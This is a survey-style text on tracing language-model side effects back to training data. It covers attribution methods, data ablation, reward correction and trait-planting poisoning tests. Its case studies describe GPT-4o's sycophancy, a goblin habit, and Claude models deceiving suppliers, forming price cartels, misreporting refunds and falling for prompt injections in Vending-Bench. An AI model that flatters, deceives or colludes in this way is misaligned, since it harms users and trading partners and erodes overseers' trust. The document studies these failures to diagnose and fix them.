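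The other two parts, the straight-line extrapolation and the approximate calculation of the inverse Hessian, were at least ten times smaller in most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give a fairly accurate estimate of how the model would change if one example lost its effect while the model's other predictions and its weights stayed close to their current values. This estimate is still useful for finding mislabelled examples. It differs from the effect of retraining from scratch without the data, so it is less useful to a team that wants to know how the retrained model would behave.

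Side effects are also hard to trace because the artifact that causes them usually appears in many examples. Removing one of Tülu 3's 2,000 or so uses of "elucidate" would hardly change the model, because it would learn the same association from the others. Each example can therefore have a negligible score even though together they cause the failure.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, took the opposite approach and retrained on a huge scale. A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts the result of training on any subset *S*′ of the data, for one test input:

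*g*(*S*′) = *w*<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>j</sub> × 1[*z*<sub>j</sub> ∈ *S*′],

where the last factor is 1 if example *j* is in the subset and 0 otherwise. The weight *w*<sub>j</sub> is therefore the estimated effect of including example *j*. To find the weights, the researchers trained networks on random subsets of a dataset, recorded how strongly each network favoured the correct answer over the next best, and fitted the formula to the results. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero, because a single prediction probably doesn't depend on all the examples.

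"Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data" trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images. Each network took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so training them all took about 1,400 processor hours. For new random subsets, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outcome of training on those subsets. The datamodels also showed that many of the networks' predictions are fragile. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images (0.4% of the data) made the network wrong, as did deliberately mislabelling 35.

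These experiments account for group effects better than influence functions do, because every subset leaves out thousands of examples at once. But nobody can train a large language model hundreds of thousands of times. Datamodels also describe what a training procedure does on average, so they can't explain a failure that depends on one model's random seed.

### Attribution for language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. To make this feasible, they approximated the Hessian separately for each layer and computed each training gradient once for dozens of test inputs. In one case, they looked for the training passages that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810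 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages merely shared short strings of words with the answer, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer asks its crew to stay.

The larger model's result looks like a plausible explanation, but Grosse and colleagues did not check it by retraining a model without the passages. The influence scores also fell nearly to zero when they reversed the order of the key phrases in a training passage. They calculated influence only for pretraining data, so their work can't identify which post-training dataset caused a chatbot's bad habit.

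*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduces a more accurate method for individual models. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so that the finished model depends only on how much each example counts. It then calculates the exact effect of counting an example slightly more or less by working backwards through every training step. Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random sets of 1% of the examples, retraining, and comparing the model's loss with the prediction. For instruction training of Gemma-2B, a small language model, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

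That is a large improvement, but random 1% removals are a mild test. Deleting every example with a particular artifact changes the data more systematically, and the straight-line extrapolation may be less accurate there. The method also requires the full record of the training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that it becomes compute-intensive when a team studies many predictions separately, and proposes approximations that need less compute.

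Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the most controlled test of influence functions so far in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every sentence they could find with that property from a body of text. They then trained one small model on the full text and another on the filtered text, and kept the test items that only the first model got right. The removed sentences are probably why it got those items right, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

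The success rate depended heavily on the property. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the same pattern. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, although an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts that link two names, such as a capital and its country, influence functions reached at most 35%.

Some of these misses may be real causes. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" also teaches a model that "boy" goes with "his", which helps with "himself". For facts, most of the highly ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Removing the sentences that supported a fact lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, so the model may have learned many of these facts partly from indirect evidence. But Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the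 differences between models could be due to chance.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting the examples. The scores still work well for choosing a few hundred examples for a person to read. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly describes explanation as the distinctive use of attribution, and argues that researchers should judge attribution methods by whether they help with decisions about pretraining data.

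### How TURF finds a trigger

A list of influential examples doesn't show what they have in common. TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) looks for the common feature directly, without gradients. Murray and colleagues designed it to produce explanations of the form "when the model sees this kind of prompt, it responds in this way".

Sometimes a keyword search is enough. Tülu 3 refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a search for that phrase in its training data turned up several refusals to give technical details of the phone. TURF is for failures where nobody knows what to search for. It works as follows:

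1. A language model describes every training prompt in ten short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and does the same for every response.
2. The software turns the phrases into embeddings and sorts those about prompts into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together.
3. Given a failure, a language model describes the bad response in ten phrases. It doesn't see the rubric, because a judge that does tends to write unhelpful phrases like "didn't follow instructions".
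4. A second judge, which does see the rubric, selects the three phrases most responsible for the failure.
5. For each of the three, the software finds the 1,000 most similar phrases about training responses and looks up the prompts that go with them.
6. It counts how often each prompt cluster occurs among these 1,000. The suspected trigger is the feature of the failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

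In the case of unwanted code, the phrase describing the bad response was "provides extensive code examples". Of the 1,000 closest matches in the training data, 831 had prompts in the cluster for highly formal and elaborate vocabulary. This led Murray and colleagues to CodeAlpaca, the coding dataset that contained most of the uses of "elucidate".

In another case, Tülu 3 sometimes said that its developer, the research institute Ai2, had made other companies' language models. TURF identified questions about who created an AI model as the likely trigger, with a count of 212. Only 220 of the 940,000 prompts in Tülu 3's training data are about its identity. These were meant to teach the model who made it, but evidently they didn't make clear that the answer applies only to Tülu 3.

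The two counts are not directly comparable, because TURF doesn't account for how common a feature is in the whole dataset. If 60% of all prompts were formal, we would expect about 600 of 1,000 matches to be formal by chance. A simple correction is to divide a feature's share of the matches by its share of the dataset. Identity prompts make up 212 of the 1,000 matches but only 220 of the 940,000 prompts in the training data. Their share of the matches is therefore roughly 900 times their share of the data, a much stronger association than the low count suggests.

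TURF also searches only the supervised fine-tuning examples, although Tülu 3 then goes through preference training and reinforcement learning. Murray and colleagues compared the model after each stage and found that the later stages strengthened some side effects and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them.

### Testing whether the data caused the failure

TURF finds correlations, which can suggest the wrong cause. For example, elaborate prompts might also be longer, and length could be the real trigger. A team therefore has to test both whether the prompt feature triggers the behaviour and whether the suspected data taught the model to respond this way.

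Researchers can test the first claim by editing prompts. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to mathematics questions, Tülu 3's use of the algebra tool it can't access rose by 50%. They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's training examples for extracting information from text, with headings such as "Context:". The model's answers became 70% shorter on average, often just a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had not had this training, showed very little change. That makes Tülu 3's data a likely cause, but the two models differ in many other ways.

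The second claim requires data ablation, which means retraining without some of the data. Murray and colleagues did this for a failure on questions about inventions. In about 250 of Tülu 3's training examples, the user asks when somebody invented something they did not invent, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the response corrects the mistake. The trained model also rejected true claims in questions of this form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not.

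The researchers retrained the model with different numbers of these corrections and of new examples in which the invention was real and the response simply answered the question. The model rejected fewer true claims when they removed the corrections, and also when they kept the corrections and added the new examples. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so neither repair did much damage to the behaviour the data were supposed to teach.

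Those 250 examples were only part of the cause. They belong to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to challenge mistaken users. When Murray and colleagues left out the whole dataset, the model contradicted users less often in general, so it also rejected true claims less often.

Another ablation examined a harmless habit, Tülu 3's tendency to end its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples follow this pattern, and 93% of the two-part problems have the phrase. Models trained with the phrase deleted from all these examples never used it. When the training data mixed examples with and without the phrase, models used it more often as the number with it increased, and less often as the number without it increased. This gradual response is stronger evidence than a single comparison, because a chance difference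 between two training runs is unlikely to produce it.

An ablation also needs a comparison that removes an equal amount of other data, since training on less data can itself change a model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) includes one. For 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. Checking attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours, even though the models were small. Murray and colleagues reduced the computation their ablations needed by leaving out reinforcement learning, so the results might not be as clear in a fully trained model.

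### Correcting the examples

Once a team knows the cause, the simplest repair is to change the data and train again. The right change depends on what is wrong with the examples.

**Relabelling** fixes wrong labels, like those that Adebayo and colleagues introduced into their pictures of birds and dogs. Attribution reduces the work, since people can check only the examples that most influence the model's mistakes. Relabelling doesn't help with artifacts, because a picture of a bird against the sky is already labelled correctly. For a language model, the equivalent is to rewrite the training response, for example by deleting "I hope it is correct" from an otherwise good solution.

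**Filtering** removes or downweights the offending examples. It works well if they have no other value, as with a group of Tülu 3's training examples that answer simple questions with short stories. In one, a parent asks how to get a child interested in reading and receives a story about a boy called Alex. But if the coding problems that contain "elucidate" were deleted, the model would also lose what it learns from them about programming. Token filtering preserves more of the useful data by keeping the example and excluding only the offending words from training.

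**Balancing** keeps the examples and adds others that break the correlation, like the questions about real inventions. If each use of "elucidate" is in a different prompt and only the ones in CodeAlpaca call for code, then about 1,700 of the 2,000 prompts lead to code. A team would need to add about 1,400 prompts that use the word and receive an answer in ordinary prose to lower that share from 85% to 50%. Balancing requires someone to identify the feature correctly. If the trigger is formal language in general, new examples with "elucidate" will fix only a small part of the problem.

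### Correcting the learning signal

Two other repairs leave the examples as they are and change what the model learns from them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain both using a standard result about training with rewards. If π<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives response *y* to prompt *x* before training, the ideal result of training is

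π\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β),

where *r* is the reward and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The reward is a single number, but it mixes many qualities. If people tend to prefer answers that happen to have bullet points, the reward includes a bonus for bullet points that nobody meant to give.

**Reward correction**, which Bhalla and colleagues call reward shaping, subtracts this bonus. It needs a detector that gives each response a score *s* for the unwanted quality, and it replaces the reward with

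*r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ*s*(*x*, *y*).

Suppose a model uses bullet points in half of its answers, and bullet points add 1 to the reward. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of bullet points by *e* (about 2.7), which raises their share to 73%. If the detector gives these answers a score of 1, the share stays at 50% when λ is 1 and falls to 27% when λ is 2. Reward correction can therefore stop a model from learning a habit and can also reduce one it already had, which filtering new data can't do by itself.

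**Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes that instruction when people use the model. If some good answers are also flattering, the added instruction might be "Flatter the user". The model already tends to flatter when told to, so training on these answers does little to make it flatter without the instruction, but it can still learn the rest of each answer. The educational control for emergent misalignment is similar because its training prompts asked for the insecure code.

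Bhalla and colleagues also study steering, which changes the model's internal activity during training to produce the unwanted quality, so the model has less need to learn it.

### The poisoning test

To compare the repairs under controlled conditions, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, using Dolci, an open collection of post-training data. For 5% of the prompts in its supervised data, they rewrote the responses to show the trait. For 5% of the prompts in its preference data, they wrote new pairs in which the preferred answer showed the trait and the rejected answer was neutral. The five traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict and mentioning goblins.

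This small share of the data was enough to teach the model all five traits. The researchers then repeated the preference training with each repair and had GPT-4.1 judge how often the trait appeared. All the repairs could reduce the traits substantially, but token filtering was less reliable for the broad ones. A mention of goblins consists of a few particular words, so excluding them removes most of what teaches the trait. Cheerfulness is spread across the whole answer, including its greetings, adjectives and omissions, so filtering out the most obviously cheerful words leaves much of the signal.

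The test did not include filtering whole examples, because that would have removed the poison and left only ordinary Dolci. The other repairs had an advantage that developers usually lack, since the researchers knew which trait they had planted and built the detector from separate examples of it.

### Showing developers what preference data teach

With real data, someone first has to discover the unwanted qualities. Bhalla and colleagues built a pipeline that, before preference training begins, lists the qualities that separate preferred from rejected answers. A person reads the list and decides which qualities the model may learn.

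The pipeline uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many features, each meant to represent one concept. One feature might be active on refusals and another on religious language. Because a single behaviour often involves several narrow features, the pipeline groups features that tend to be active together. It then measures how much more active each group is on the preferred answer than on the rejected one.

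A general average would show, for example, that preferred answers contain more refusals. It wouldn't show whether they refuse dangerous requests or harmless ones. The software therefore also groups the prompts and calculates, for each combination of a prompt group and an answer group,

Δ = (average difference on these prompts) − (average difference on all other prompts).

Suppose preferred answers to physics questions score 0.30 higher for flattery than rejected ones, and the difference on other prompts is 0.05. Δ is then 0.25, which suggests that training on the data would increase flattery specifically in answers to physics questions. A second version of the analysis starts from a group of answer features and looks for the topics on which people most strongly favour or reject answers with those features. Subtracting the average for the remaining data matters here too, because preferred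 answers may be longer and so activate more features on every topic. A language model writes a description of each group, and an interactive viewer shows the strongest combinations with typical examples.

To check the predictions, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's preference data and compared its answers before and after. The analysis that starts from answer features explained 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed. The one that starts from prompts explained 58%, understandably less because many of its prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data. Both checks used prompts from Dolci, so they show that the pipeline predicts changes on familiar kinds of prompts, but not that it would predict an effect on unrelated subjects, such as emergent misalignment.

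The pipeline found several things in Dolci that its builders presumably did not intend. Some of the preferred answers comply with unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer harmful requests on standard safety tests after preference training. Other examples reward writing questionable fan fiction, flattering people with speculative theories of physics, recognising which benchmark a question comes from, and adding links to answers on sensitive subjects. Most of the links in the trained model's answers were invented.

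### How well the repairs worked on Dolci

Preference training on Dolci also made the model use more bold text, tables, emojis, dashes and horizontal lines. Bhalla and colleagues tried to correct these one at a time. Token filtering and reward correction worked best and generally had little effect on accuracy in other tasks. The success of token filtering is consistent with the poisoning test, since this formatting consists of specific characters.

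The repairs were not very precise, though. Targeting bold text could also reduce tables and emojis, because many of the detectors respond to elaborate formatting in general. Detectors based on a sparse autoencoder separated the styles better but removed less of the one they targeted, perhaps because a single feature can cover bold text in one context and miss it in another.

The researchers tested fixes for the weakened refusals on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only reward correction fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting, which they left out of the results, gave no consistent improvement even though it had worked on the planted traits, so a method that repairs artificial traits may fail on real ones.

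The behaviours tied to particular prompts were the hardest to correct. Even with the best repair for each, only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Flattery about physics overlaps with general flattery, which the model already showed at a high rate before preference training. Increasing λ only brought flattery back to about that level, and very large values of λ lowered the model's accuracy on other tasks.

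The fan fiction persisted for a similar reason. Bhalla and colleagues had filtered the examples out of the preference data by searching for typical patterns, but preference training still made the behaviour somewhat more common. When they applied a version of their pipeline to the supervised data from the previous training stage, they found a much larger group of the same kind of stories. The model had already learned to write them, and other examples in the preference data may have reinforced the behaviour.

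## Three investigations of deployed language models

Outsiders can rarely trace a commercial model's habits the way Murray and colleagues traced Tülu 3's, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three side effects in deployed models. One model flattered its users, several kept mentioning goblins, and one became dishonest after training on business skills.

### GPT-4o and flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive. Instead, the model became sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, some of them for deeply personal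 advice.

The update had passed OpenAI's checks. It generally did well on offline tests of mathematics, programming, chat and personality. OpenAI then gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

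The only warning came from some of the experienced model designers who talk to each new model before launch. They reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh this vague impression against good test results. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

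The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update included a new reward based on the same kind of rating. If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on those ratings will make the model more flattering, and the flattery will then look like an improvement in the test. The held-out newsgroup posts had the same weakness.

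OpenAI monitored the model for two days after the launch. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals clearly showed that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

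OpenAI attributes the problem to a combination of changes in the update, which was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose the old training scored a frank answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifted the balance 0.08 points towards flattery. Any one change would leave the frank answer ahead by 0.12, so testing them one at a time would not reveal that all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04.

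The explanation is plausible but tentative. OpenAI described it as an early assessment and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". The return to more balanced answers after the rollback is good evidence that the update caused the flattery. But the rollback undid every change at once, so it can't show whether the thumbs-up reward was mainly responsible. OpenAI also didn't publish results for a version trained without that reward. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

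A rollback also discards an update's improvements, so OpenAI still had to find a way to use feedback without encouraging flattery. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement.

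### ChatGPT's goblins

The second OpenAI investigation took much longer, partly because the behaviour was harmless. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but both words were still too rare to seem alarming.

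Mentions of the creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and a new analysis found them concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

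This made an internet fashion an unlikely cause, since a fashion should have affected all the settings more evenly. The Nerdy prompt might simply have encouraged whimsical language, or training might have taught the model to use these words. OpenAI suspected training because the mentions had increased from one model release to the next.

The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had given to the same task during reinforcement learning. They checked which reward signals scored the answers with creature words higher. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets.

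OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that could produce 76.2% is 21, with answers that mention creatures scoring higher in 16 of them. If the datasets were independent and either kind of answer was equally likely to score higher in each, a result of 16 or more out of 21 would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and that might have raised its score. Scoring each answer again with only the creature replaced would have shown whether the creature or the other playfulness was responsible.

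The reward explains why mentions of creatures became common in the Nerdy setting, but training applied the reward only there, and a third of the mentions of goblins appeared in other settings. OpenAI therefore tracked the mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if the mentions doubled from 2% to 4% of answers with the prompt, they would also roughly double without it, perhaps from 0.05% to 0.1%. A habit can therefore spread to every setting but seem confined to one because it is much more common there.

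OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training. Something else in the same training run could have raised both rates, and only a run without the Nerdy reward would rule this out. But the conclusion fits other evidence that a behaviour learned in one context can appear in others.

The company also described how the habit could grow from one model to the next. Developers reuse some of a model's answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised training. If a reward makes goblins more common in those answers, a model trained on them mentions goblins even more often. When the researchers searched GPT-5.5's supervised data, they found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". They also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

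GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. This drop is limited evidence about the reward, because total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds if Nerdy users had switched to settings with the ordinary rate of goblins, whether the prompt or the training had caused the problem. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing the creature words.

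These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that setting. The Nerdy prompt can't have caused this increase, so it is better evidence that the habit had entered the model through training. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there telling it to avoid goblins.

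The instruction suppresses the habit but does not remove it from the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for people who want the model to mention goblins again. OpenAI did not report how often a model trained with the corrected reward and filtered data mentions them, so the effect of this more permanent repair is unknown.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and business training

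Dishonesty in business is a more serious problem than goblins, and removing its suspected cause had a clearer downside. Much of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a language model runs a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email and sets prices. Its score is the money in its account at the end.

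Claude Opus 4.7 earned a lot of money, some of it dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier pattern of deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Opus 4.7, its predecessor Opus 4.6 and a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. This included forming price cartels, lying about paying refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model's tests and reports that some of Opus 4.7's training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". That training had focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, such as other AI systems that try to cheat the model. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, released in May 2026.

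Anthropic doesn't describe the training data or the experiment behind this finding. Exercises scored by profit may have rewarded bluffing, for instance about a rival supplier's offer. It is also unclear whether Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview received the same training. If they didn't, something else must also be able to cause this behaviour.

Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking of the earlier kind in Opus 4.8, but it still found price-fixing, though less than before. In one run, the model agreed with its competitors to raise the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and it often threatened a price war against competitors that broke such agreements. Anthropic's summary of the same tests is therefore somewhat too favourable in reporting no clear instances of the concerning behaviour seen in earlier models.

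Opus 4.8 was also more honest in tests unrelated to business. Anthropic asked models to summarise a record of unsuccessful programming work. Opus 4.8 failed to mention important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7 did not do much better than Mythos Preview. In another test, the existing code mishandled faulty data, for instance by counting broken measurements as zero. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model that never reported the resulting false figures. On four tests of factual knowledge, it gave the fewest wrong answers of the six models compared, mainly because it more often admitted that it didn't know.

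Anthropic doesn't attribute these wider gains to the removal of the business training. Opus 4.8 is a new model with other changes to its training, and any of them could have contributed.

The table shows some of Anthropic's results for the two models. The last three rows give the share of single prompt injection attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering and had no additional safeguards. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides a malicious instruction in something the model reads while doing a task, such as an email or a web page.

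| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about deliberately misleading code | 25% | 0% |
| Vending-Bench balance, maximum reasoning effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Vending-Bench balance, high reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Successful attacks, coding | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Successful attacks, computer use | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Successful attacks, browser use | 40.0% | 31.5% |

Anthropic attributes the lower balances to the missing training, which left Opus 4.8 more vulnerable to scammers and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs' observations support this. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.7 also negotiated prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted.

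But part of the gap has another cause. Opus 4.8 finished almost $8,000 behind Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, but only about $2,200 behind at high effort. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning at maximum effort, which filled its limited working memory sooner. The software replaced older material with summaries more than twice as often, so the model probably lost track of useful details. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. These failures look more like poor memory or planning than an effect of losing the training against scammers.

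### Did the repair weaken resistance to prompt injection?

Some commentators infer that removing the training against adversarial agents also made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable to prompt injection. This is plausible, because falling for a scam and obeying a hidden instruction both involve trusting a message that deserves suspicion. Anthropic reports the increased vulnerability but doesn't connect it to the removed training.

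Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 in coding and computer use but less vulnerable in browser use. The browser comparison is biased towards Opus 4.8 because professional attackers developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on the other models. The computer-use test has only 14 cases, so its figures are rough, but the difference is large. With 200 attempts at each case, the attacker succeeded at least once in seven cases with Opus 4.8 and in one with Opus 4.7.

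Another possible explanation is that Anthropic deliberately trained Opus 4.8 to be less suspicious of ordinary material, which alone could have made some attacks easier. Anthropic reports that the model less often mistakes harmless material for an attack, and considers this a better balance between resisting attacks and raising false alarms. To tell the explanations apart, Anthropic would have to train Opus 4.8 with and without the business data and compare the two versions.

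Anthropic's products include detectors that look for signs of an attack in the model's internal activity. The company concludes that such safeguards close the gap between the two models in practice. Its own figures support this for browser use, where the safeguards cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 to 0.5%, compared with 4.2% for Opus 4.7. They don't support it for computer use, where 5.1% of attempts still succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.6% against Opus 4.7. The gap in coding was smaller, at 2.1% and 0.4%.

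### The behaviour returns in later models

Anthropic was already working on training that would improve business skills without encouraging unethical behaviour, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 again used deceptive negotiating tactics, such as telling a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that did not exist. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the cartel counts alone are weak evidence of a change.

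In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record average balance of $11,182 in another Vending-Bench run while inventing supplier bids. Neither report identifies the training behind these results. Anthropic may have reintroduced similar data, or the behaviour may have come from another source, such as general training to achieve goals. Leaving a dataset out of one model's training does not prevent the next model from learning the same behaviour from other data.

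Some evidence also suggested that Opus 4.8 had not become more principled. When it declined to collude, its written reasoning tended to mention the risk of punishment, whereas that of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had appealed to ethics. Opus 4.8 also often recognised that it was in a simulation. Its restraint in Vending-Bench may therefore be a poor predictor of how it behaves when it expects no penalty.

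### How people noticed, and what proved the cause

Expert testers sensed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had changed before users complained, and OpenAI's goblin count began with one researcher's suggestion. Neither problem was discovered because a model failed a launch test. Anthropic doesn't say whether its own monitoring or the outside tests first exposed Opus 4.7's dishonesty. Opus 4.7 scored very well on Vending-Bench, so someone had to read how it had made its money to find the dishonesty there.

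The strongest causal evidence differs across the three cases. For GPT-4o, it is the rollback, which compares two complete models but doesn't separate the effects of the individual changes between them. For the goblin habit, it is the audit of the rewards, together with the habit's persistence in GPT-5.5. This evidence points to a specific part of the training, but most of it is correlational. For Opus 4.7, outsiders have Anthropic's statement and a comparison with a successor that differs in many ways. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published a data ablation that changed only the suspected examples, as Murray and colleagues did with Tülu 3's questions about inventions.

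An ablation is expensive for a model of this size, and a company under pressure may reasonably fix the problem first. OpenAI could stop the flattery within days, without knowing its exact cause, by going back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which was still good enough to use. It couldn't do the same with the references to goblins, because they had been increasing since at least GPT-5.1 and going back to a version without them would have meant giving up several generations of improvements.

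## Correcting a model through explanations of its predictions

When no earlier version of a model is good enough to go back to, its developers have to correct the one they have. They can show people what the model based its answers on and ask them to mark what it should not have used. Correcting an answer alone doesn't show why it was wrong. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, give the example of an engineer, Alice, who moves a message about hockey from her colleague Bob into her sports folder. The move doesn't show whether her reason was the topic or the sender, so her mail program may start filing all of Bob's messages under sports. If Alice can see that the program relies on Bob's name, she can correct exactly that.

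### Explanation, feedback and update

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe the process as a cycle. Software produces an explanation of the model's behaviour, a person responds to it, and the developers use the response to update the model. The cycle can then repeat with the updated model. The person need not be a developer. For a classifier of medical records, for example, a doctor can better judge which words matter.

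Thirteen of the fifteen studies in their survey used local explanations, which each cover a single prediction. These are detailed, but somebody has to read a lot of them to learn how the model behaves in general. The studies updated their models in three ways:

- Four changed the model's parameters directly. This is fast because it needs no retraining, but people can only do it if they can understand what each parameter means.
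- Eleven changed the training data and retrained the model, which works for any kind of model.
- Four changed the training process, for instance by adding a term to the loss.

Four studies combined two of these, and none tested which works best for a given task or model.

### How LIME scores words

In some classifiers each word has its own weight, so the weights already explain the predictions. For other models, Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs only the model's outputs. It works as follows:

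1. The software makes thousands of variants of a text by deleting random sets of words.
2. It runs the classifier on each variant and records the probability of the class in question.
3. It fits a simple formula in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount.
4. It shows the user the few words that matter most in this formula.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula *g* that minimises

Σ<sub>z</sub> π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))<sup>2</sup>, with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)<sup>2</sup>/σ<sup>2</sup>),

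where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's output for variant *z*, and *D* is the distance between the variant and the original text *x*. The factor π makes variants that resemble the original count for more, and σ sets how quickly this weight falls off. A limit on the number of words in *g* keeps the explanation short.

Suppose a classifier gives a newsgroup post a 90% probability of being about atheism. The probability is 40% without the word "Posting", 95% without "God" and 45% without either. A formula that starts at 45%, adds 50 points for "Posting" and subtracts 5 for "God" fits all four results. Used as an explanation, this formula would show that the prediction depends almost entirely on "Posting".

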